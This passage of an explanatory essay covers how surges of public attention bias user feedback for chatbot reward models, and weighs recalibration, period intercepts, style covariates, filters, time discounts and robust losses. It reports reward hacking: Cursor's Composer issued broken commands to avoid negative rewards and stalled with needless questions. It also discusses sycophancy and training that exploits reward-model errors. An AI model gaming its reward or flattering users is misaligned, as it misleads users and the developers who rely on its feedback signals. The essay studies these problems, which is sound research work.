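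A few hundred new labels are also too few to train a reward model from scratch. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reward models of every size tested did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons improved the models, but repeating the same ones four times did not. A small weekly sample would therefore have to be used to adjust an existing reward model, and the adjusted model would keep any errors the sample was too small to reveal.

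### What could replace the CDC's figures?

People judging the same answer often disagree with each other and even with their own earlier judgments, whereas counts of the same doctor visits should match. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Their analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six cases appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated cases 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs.

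Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both varied than for people who were steady in both. In three of four tests, predictions for the less steady group also got worse as time passed after training.

Such a decline is normally a reason to refit, but it is unclear which answers the new model should match. Some participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics in later sessions. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and their choices alone cannot show which. If they were tired, refitting to the latest session would treat the effects of fatigue as a change of mind.

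Kidney allocation is an unusually hard subject, and the participants were laypeople judging invented patients, so ratings of everyday chatbot answers may be steadier. Averaging across many raters also tends to cancel out independent lapses, but not the effect of public excitement, which pushes many people in the same direction at once.

Later reflection is another candidate, since people may know more about an answer after they have used it. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks users to rate a chatbot conversation immediately and again when a related email suggests they may have acted on it. In a two-week trial, eight participants rated 71 conversations both times, an average of 44 hours apart. They changed 40 of their trust ratings, 32 of them downward. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace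 policy that a chatbot described, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

The result suggests that immediate ratings may be too generous, but the evidence is weak. The fall in trust had a p-value of 0.045, and trust was one of five qualities that Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested. If there were no real changes and the tests were independent, at least one of the five would have a p-value that low by chance about 21 percent of the time. The 71 conversations also came from only eight people, and 69 percent of all the recorded conversations were about homework.

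The table compares these options with two others: whether the task succeeded, and retention, meaning whether users keep coming back.

| Reference measure | Advantage | Main weakness | Effect of a surge in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | Experts can grade a random sample without knowing the dates | Expensive, and experts disagree | Experts may share the excitement |
| Later reflection | Users have had time to check the answer | Few people respond, and memories fade | The second rating may fall in the same surge |
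| Task outcome | Often does not depend on anyone's opinion | Many tasks have no clear outcome | Usually small |
| Retention | Covers every user | Habit, price and attachment also affect it | News about the company can make people join or leave |

Expert ratings are the most practical general choice, provided the experts grade a random mix of answers from before and during the surge. Retention is the least suitable of the four. A reference measure has to be free of the proxy signal's bias, and OpenAI's live tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update were not.

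### Outcomes that arrive too late

A good reference measure may become available long after the developer needs it. Cursor updates its Composer model about every five hours. At that rate, it would release about nine versions in the 44 hours between the two ratings in the browser study, and about 34 during a seven-day test like Meta's. It might take three months to learn whether advice about a career or a medical treatment was right, and more than 400 versions could be released in that time.

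Delay is less of a problem for influenza nowcasts than for reward models. Rates of influenza-like illness usually change slowly, so last week's figure is already a good estimate of this week's. Reward models have no equivalent, because knowing that 80 percent of last week's answers were good does not help anyone decide which of two new answers is better.

A late label keeps some of its value. A treatment recommendation that turns out to be wrong is still a useful example of a bad answer, even after the chatbot that gave it has been retired. But newer versions may make different mistakes, and the old outcome doesn't help with those.

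Early outcomes can also be misleading. Suppose 20 of 100 recommendations are bad, but only five fail within a week. A reward model refitted after that week, with every recommendation that has not failed counted as good, would learn that 95 percent were good. It would also learn to avoid only mistakes that show up quickly. The incomplete early plague counts from Madagascar had the same defect. Waiting for complete outcomes removes this bias but delays the correction further.

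### Training exploits the reward model's errors

Training against a reward model systematically favors the responses that the reward model scores too highly. Influenza nowcasting is different because people do not normally check a nowcast before deciding what to search for.

Even random errors cause this problem. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average error across all responses is zero, but responses that score 2 have an average true quality of only 1, because on average half of their score is error. Experts who graded ordinary responses would find no average gap between score and quality, even though the high-scoring responses that training favors are overrated. Recalibration therefore needs trusted labels for the newly trained model's own responses.

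Gao and colleagues measured how much such errors can worsen a model's responses. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the source of truth and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimized responses against a smaller model, the large model's score first rose and then fell.

They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of responses has moved from its starting point. When they generated $n$ responses and chose the one with the highest score, the gain in the true score closely followed

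$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Going twice as far as the best distance therefore wipes out the entire improvement, while the reward model's own scores keep rising.

The amount of useful optimization depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved, for a simplified model, that the average gain in true quality is at most

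$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that any given response is a possible answer to the current prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise this limit. If $p$ is 1 percent, for example, 44,000 comparisons justify choosing the best of at most about 2,400 responses, and 1,540 comparisons justify choosing the best of at most about 85. A developer who trusts only the labels collected since a surge began therefore has reason to optimize much less until more of them are available.

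Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain grows with the number of comparisons, again with a large reward model as the source of truth. The predicted curve fitted well, even when random noise changed about a third of the labels. But for the smallest reward models, a simple logarithm fitted about as well. The noise was also independent from one label to the next, unlike the errors caused by an attention shift.

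### Does repeated retraining fix this?

New labels on the latest responses can expose the errors that training has just exploited. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. If a developer covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true score increases by

$$\beta\, d \ln k$$

compared with a single round. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so the benefit of each additional round shrinks. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. It also leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, and with it the loss from the random errors described above.

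*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested retraining in a four-round simulation. A fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters, and the trained models were much smaller. After one round, heavy optimization drove the true score below zero. After four rounds, the score stayed positive, but most methods improved little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained.

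Two of the findings show how retraining differs from ARGO:

- **Old labels.** Training on all the labels collected so far worked best, whereas ARGO discards data after two years. But the simulated rater never changed its standards, so old labels could not go out of date. With real raters, keeping everything would also mean keeping the labels from every past surge.
- **Old errors.** ARGO starts each week from the CDC's figures, so its own past errors do not accumulate. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's chatbot, it did not recover from overoptimization in the second round, despite new labels. Restarting each time from the original model was the most reliable method.

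Rapid updates did not prevent this kind of exploitation at Cursor either. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's post, Composer learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative rewards, and to put off editing code by asking unnecessary questions. The approach still helped modestly, reducing users' dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent.

Training can also change what users want. Performative prediction, a theory dating from 2020, covers models that influence the data used to evaluate and retrain them. Wolf and colleagues cite it as earlier work on such feedback loops. Its central question is whether repeated refitting converges, and if so, to what.

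An invented example shows why settling down is not enough. Suppose flattery adds nothing to the quality of an answer, but users rate flattering answers 10 points too high. The developer trains the chatbot accordingly, and users who get used to flattery come to expect it. If $b_t$ is the bonus for flattery that the reward model learns in round $t$, users' ratings in the next round contain a bonus of

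$$b_{t+1} = 10 + 0.5\,b_t$$

The bonus rises from 10 to 15, then to 17.5, and approaches 20, so the reward model ends up overrating flattery by twice as much as at the start. Recalibration to users' ratings nevertheless appears to be working, because the reward model's prediction error halves each time, from 5 points to 2.5 to 1.25. The bonus would grow without limit if users responded more strongly, with 1.2 in place of 0.5, and would shrink if they grew tired of flattery.

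In any of these cases, grades from independent experts who gave no credit for flattery would reveal the error. Retraining the reward model on those grades could correct it, but retraining more often on users' ratings would only make the model learn the same error sooner.

### Which tasks suit recalibration?

Recalibration is easiest for work that a computer can check, such as code with hidden tests or mathematics with formal proofs. These checks can produce tens of thousands of labels quickly and at low cost, and news coverage does not affect the results. However, a developer can usually train on the results directly, so there is less need to correct users' ratings. The tests also have to cover what matters, or the model will learn to exploit the gaps in them too.

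Recalibration is more useful for work that experts can check, but only slowly. An expert might need an hour to verify the sources in a research summary, while thousands of users rate similar summaries in seconds. This case is the closest match to influenza surveillance, which also has a slow, trusted measure and a fast, biased one. Expert grades for a weekly random sample could show whether a surge in approval reflected better summaries. Correcting the ranking of individual summaries would take many more expert grades.

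For matters of taste, such as humor or writing style, there may be no better measure than people's reactions. Developers could still repeat some questions, as Keswani and colleagues did, by asking raters to grade the same set of old answers every month. Because the answers stay the same, a general rise in their ratings must come from a change in the raters. If the ratings rise during a product launch and fall back a few weeks later, excitement is the likely cause, and the developer can give that month's labels less weight.

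If the ratings stay high, people's tastes may have changed, and the developer should probably update the reward model to match. Questions of value are harder, because a lasting change in opinion about who should receive a kidney does not show that the new opinion is better. Before recalibrating, the developer would have to decide whose judgment to use as the target, and from what time.

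## Do covariates, spike filters and weights work for AI feedback?

Recalibration needs a steady supply of trusted labels, which many developers lack. The other corrections used for influenza data need fewer or none. A developer can add a term for attention to the model, discard feedback from a surge in attention, or give some of it less weight. How well these methods work depends on how the surge changes people's ratings. If people rate every response more generously, the effect is easy to remove, but a new preference for one style of response is much harder to correct.

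### Period effects and interactions

Suppose the log-odds that response $i$ gets a thumbs-up in period $t$ are

$$\operatorname{logit} P_{it} = q_i + a_t + b_t s_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of response $i$, and $a_t$ is a period effect that raises or lowers approval of every response. The style variable $s_i$ is 1 for a flattering response and 0 for a frank one, so $b_t$ is the extra appeal of flattery in period $t$. The product $b_t s_i$ is an interaction because the effect of style depends on the period.

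In this invented example, a frank answer has quality 1 and a flattering answer has quality 0.5. Both $a_t$ and $b_t$ are 0 in an ordinary week, and each surge raises one of them to 1.

| Week | Thumbs-up, frank | Thumbs-up, flattering | Frank answer wins a direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| People are more generous ($a_t = 1$) | 88% | 82% | 62% |
| Flattery is more appealing ($b_t = 1$) | 73% | 82% | 38% |

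The last column assumes that one person compares both answers at the same time. The difference between their scores is then

$$(q_A + a_t + b_t s_A) - (q_B + a_t + b_t s_B) = (q_A - q_B) + b_t(s_A - s_B)$$

The period effect cancels, but the interaction remains unless both answers have the same style.

A regression on thumbs-up clicks needs a separate intercept for each period, so that it compares responses only with others from the same week. Without these intercepts, a developer who tested the frank answer in the ordinary week (73 percent) and the flattering one in the generous week (82 percent) would choose the flattering answer, which is worse. The regression also has to use log-odds, because the frank answer's lead is 0.5 in log-odds in both weeks but falls from 11 percentage points to 6 in the generous week.

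A period intercept also absorbs any real change in average quality. If a new version reaches every user in the same week as the news, $a_t$ includes the effects of both. To separate them, the developer needs something that stays the same, such as an old version still served to a few users.

No intercept can remove the interaction, because people choose the flattering answer more often that week. This can happen even if nobody's taste changes. Suppose regular users judge answers as they did in the ordinary week, while newcomers add 1.5 to the score of a flattering answer. The frank answer then wins 62 percent of comparisons among regulars and 27 percent among newcomers. If a surge raises newcomers from 10 to 60 percent of raters, the frank answer's overall share falls from 58.7 to 41.0 percent.

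### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Votes on Chatbot Arena show a real period effect. Visitors to the site compare answers from two anonymous models, then pick one, declare a tie or vote that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 percent, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024 it rose faster, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. The same voters became harsher over time, so newcomers alone do not explain the change.

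Chen and colleagues then estimated each month's effect from pairs that did not include the model they were correcting. Subtracting that effect cut the average rise by 86 percent, from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. This is good evidence that unchanged models can reveal a shared period effect. However, the drift was slow, and voters did not know which models they were judging. Users of a company's own app do know, so news about the company could favor one model over another, which would be an interaction.

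### Controlling for length and style

The closest tested precedents for an attention covariate adjust for the style of a response. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, has a language model compare a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The judge tends to prefer long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, modeled the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

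$$\operatorname{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta\text{length}}{\operatorname{sd}(\Delta\text{length})}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms are the models' strengths, the $\phi$ term is the effect of length, and the last term allows for instructions that suit one model better. Because $\tanh$ levels off, a very large difference in length counts little more than a large one. After fitting the equation, they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

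Telling the baseline model to be concise or detailed moved its win rate between 22.9 and 64.3 percent before this correction, and between 41.9 and 51.6 percent after it. One version of GPT-4 rose 20 places in the ranking. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for that gain is weak (p = 0.07).

Chatbot Arena's voters also liked long answers, so agreement with them does not prove that the correction isolated quality. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that ran the site added style differences to its own Bradley–Terry regression:

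$$P(A \succ B) = \operatorname{logistic}\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right)$$

Each $z_k$ is the normalized difference between the two answers in length, headers, bold text or lists. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and the other three had coefficients of 0.031 or less. A one-unit lead in length would therefore raise an answer's chance of winning an even match from 50 to 56 percent. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that longer answers may also be better, for example when they explain their reasoning.

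Others have since added more covariates. Chatbot Arena, later renamed Arena, tested adjustments for emoji and tone and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. The ranking in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also adjusts for loading time and for whether a model was already part of the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first to fourth in that ranking when the style adjustments were applied.

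It is still unclear whether adjusted rankings measure capability better than unadjusted ones. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. But comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the new order was more accurate, so the researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

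Style effects also vary with context, so a fixed coefficient may not be enough. Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text was much less strongly associated with winning in longer conversations. In August 2025, Arena stopped using style control by default for search models because style affected those votes differently (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

### What an attention covariate would look like

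None of these adjustments includes public attention. The obvious candidate is news volume, $M_t$, but on its own it would cancel from any comparison, since it is the same for both answers. It has to multiply a difference between them:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(A \succ B) = (q_A - q_B) + (c + dM_t)(s_A - s_B)$$

Here $c$ is the usual appeal of flattery and $d$ is how much that appeal grows with each unit of news. The developer would fit the equation, then predict people's choices with news at its ordinary level. In the invented example, the surge adds 1 to flattery's appeal. Removing that increase raises the frank answer's score difference from −0.5 to 0.5 and its win rate from 38 to 62 percent. If the news concerns one subject, the developer would need a similar term for answers that mention that subject.

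News volume varies only over time, so a year with two big stories provides little evidence about $d$. The study of MRSA searches had the same difficulty. Account age and referral source (how a user reached the site) are more informative because they vary among people who rate answers on the same day. Like importance weighting, adjusting for them can restore the usual mix of raters, but it cannot correct for a change in how regular users judge answers.

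Arena has added something close to a covariate for the source of a vote. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. These votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a regression term for each bias. Its open-source ranking code supports contextual features, so testing one for account age would mainly require the data.

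The main danger is that the regression attributes a real loss of quality to attention. Dubois and colleagues showed the same problem with answer length. They cut most of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving only good ones at full length. The regression attributed the losses to length, so the altered answers had a win rate of 25.9 percent with the length correction, compared with 3.7 percent without it. Penalizing large length coefficients reduced the corrected rate to 12.2 percent, which was still far too high. If a chatbot gets worse the same week it makes headlines, an attention covariate could hide the decline in the same way.

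### Dropping, holding and down-weighting feedback

Arena faced a surge of this kind in 2025, when Google's image model "nano-banana" became popular. Some users asked for pictures in the section for questions about uploaded images, where the models could not make any. Arena used a language model to find those requests and excluded the votes on them. This kept legitimate votes from the same days, whereas Steam excludes whole periods. But Arena could do this only because the mistake was visible in the prompt. Public excitement can influence a user without leaving any sign there.

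Other filters target unusual behavior. Arena removes votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, but each person in an excited crowd may look normal. The *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) of LMArena, as Arena was then called, describes a limit on how many votes the most repeated prompts can contribute. This limit and related rules remove about 10 percent of votes. The limit should help when thousands of people copy a viral prompt.

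Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found that removing a very small fraction of votes could change which models ranked highest. They looked for the most influential votes, so a typical filter should affect rankings less, but a developer should still compare results with and without it.

The next table applies three treatments to the earlier example. The frank answer wins 58.7 percent of the developer's 8,000 comparisons from ordinary weeks and 41.0 percent of the 2,000 from a surge. The right figure is still 58.7 percent if excitement caused the drop, but it is now 41.0 percent if an update has made frank answers less accurate.

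| Treatment of the surge | Estimated win rate | Error if the cause is excitement | Error if the cause is a real fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 55.2% | −3.5 points | +14.2 points |
| Give it a quarter of the usual weight | 57.7% | −1.0 | +16.7 |
| Drop it | 58.7% | 0 | +17.7 |

Down-weighting is never exactly right, but it is a reasonable compromise when the developer has to act before learning the cause. Holding the feedback while someone investigates is safer, but the delay is a problem, especially for models on a fast schedule like Cursor's. Under Arena's evaluation policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model tested before its release keeps a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive.

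A developer can also drop feedback from training and still act on it. For example, if a server cuts a language model's answers short, training the model cannot repair the server, so those complaints should go to the engineers. A filter is dangerous when it removes a surge of feedback from both the training data and the dashboards that people use to find faults.

### Why favoring recent feedback can backfire

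Keeping everything in the last example barely registers the real fault, because ordinary comparisons outnumber recent ones four to one. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, address this with a time discount. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the starting model was. Their version multiplies the loss for a comparison from step $t$ by

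$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

where $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps.

One test of discounting used one reward model to label comparisons, then switched to another partway through 100 time steps. When the switch came late and changed most of the labels, discounting improved accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. In another test, the preferences drifted gradually from those of survey respondents in the United States to those in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting was over 60 percent accurate, compared with about 55 percent for standard methods. Adding the time step to the prompt, a simple kind of covariate, made little difference.

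All the drift was simulated, and the researchers measured accuracy against the newest preferences. That is the right test for a lasting change of taste. After an attention shift, however, the newest labels are the contaminated ones. Suppose a surge fills the last five of 100 equal steps:

| Discount | Share of total weight on the surge | Estimated win rate of the frank answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 57.8% |
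| $\gamma = 0.95$ | 23% | 54.7% |
| $\gamma = 0.9$ | 41% | 51.5% |
| $\gamma = 0.7$ | 83% | 44.0% |

The correct figure is still 58.7 percent, so the strongest discount reverses the ranking. The surge's influence also fades quickly under that discount once ordinary feedback resumes. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a moving window of 100 steps, the surge counts for less than it would without a discount only after about 30 steps.

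Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe a similar trade-off in rankings. A score updated after every vote adapts to change but never settles on a stable value. Fitting the score to all the votes makes it stable, but it then no longer adapts. A developer could discount old feedback and withhold the newest until after a check on trusted labels. This would slow the response to real changes but keep a brief surge from dominating.

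### Losses designed for random errors

Robust preference losses assume that some labels are wrong and reduce their influence. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each choice has the same chance $\varepsilon$, below one half, of being recorded the wrong way around. If $L(w,l)$ is the loss for preferring $w$ to $l$, they replace it with

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

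This method applies the backward correction for noisy labels to comparisons. In a test on writing positive film reviews with 40 percent of the labels flipped, its average reward was 0.99, as good as training on clean labels, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO. The theory implies that it needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as training on clean labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of labels flipped, or 25 times as many at 40 percent.

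*ROPO* (2024) proves that random label flips pull the preferences DPO learns toward 50 percent, by an amount proportional to the flip rate. If the frank answer should win 62 percent of comparisons, flipping a fifth of the labels reduces this to 57 percent. The frank answer stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. But an attention shift, such as a surge of enthusiasm for flattery, can push it below 50 percent, because the errors all favor the flattering answer.

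The correction can then make matters worse. During the surge the frank answer wins 41 percent. With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.2, the robust loss treats that figure as a blurred version of a more extreme one:

$$\frac{0.41 - 0.2}{1 - 0.4} = 0.35$$

The trained model would therefore favor flattery more strongly than the contaminated data do.

*CompassDPO* (2026) randomly flipped up to 30 percent of the labels in a safety dataset and found that this loss and a more conservative one slowed the damage, but performance still dropped noticeably with both. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) let the chance of a flip depend on the example, which is closer to an attention shift. Its method learned to separate flipped from unflipped labels and outperformed the standard robust losses. Such a method might learn that errors are common for flattering answers about a subject in the news. But if most raters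 favor those answers, their choices alone cannot show whether they are mistaken or have changed their minds.

### An experiment with a known surge

A developer could compare all these corrections by adding an artificial surge to real feedback. The starting point would be logged ratings from a quiet period, for a model that did not change. The experiment would then have five steps:

1. Set aside a random sample of responses for experts to grade, without telling them about the surge.
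2. Alter the feedback from a chosen period in one of the ways listed below, and keep an unaltered copy.
3. Give the altered data to analysts who do not know when the surge occurred, or whether there was one. Have them apply each correction separately.
4. Train a reward model and then a chatbot on each corrected dataset, with the same settings and several random seeds. Do the same for the clean data and the uncorrected surge.
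5. Have experts compare the chatbots' new answers with those of a fixed reference model.

| Change to the data | How to create it | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| More generosity | Turn 56% of thumbs-down on frank answers and 52% on flattering ones into thumbs-up | Same as clean data |
| More taste for flattery | Turn 52% of thumbs-down on flattering answers into thumbs-up | Same as clean data |
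| More newcomers | Resample ratings until new accounts supply 60% | Same as clean data |
| A real fault | Substitute answers from a weaker model and collect new ratings | Training still learns from the complaints |

The percentages reproduce the shifts in the first example. For instance, changing 52 percent of the flattering answer's thumbs-down ratings to thumbs-up raises its approval from 62 to 82 percent.

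If $Q$ is the share of comparisons that a chatbot wins according to the experts, the success of a correction is

$$\frac{Q_{\text{corrected}} - Q_{\text{surge}}}{Q_{\text{clean}} - Q_{\text{surge}}}$$

If the win rate is 60 percent with clean data, 50 percent with the uncorrected surge and 57 percent with a correction, the correction has recovered 70 percent of the loss. Measuring each win rate to within 3 points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 1,070 expert comparisons per chatbot. The artificial surge has to be large enough to lower the win rate clearly, because when the loss is close to zero, the percentage recovered is meaningless. The developer should also test every correction on unaltered data, because a filter that removes good feedback in quiet weeks also does harm.

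This experiment could refute the theory's predictions. Period intercepts should correct for generosity but not for a taste for flattery. Time discounts should do worst when the surge comes last and much better when it comes early. Losses designed for random flips should exaggerate a one-sided surge that has already reversed people's choices. Dropping the data from the surge should work well in the first three cases and fail in the fourth.

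A simpler first version could reuse Son and colleagues' design, with one reward model for the early labels and another for the late ones. They treated the change as real and scored the results against the late labels. Scoring the same models against the early labels would treat the change as contamination and show how much worse a method that adapts well to real change performs when the change is false.

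Artificial surges are simpler than real ones because real surges also change what people ask about. A single round of training leaves out the feedback loop between a chatbot and its users' ratings. Testing that loop would require at least a second round, with new ratings from people who had used each chatbot for a while.
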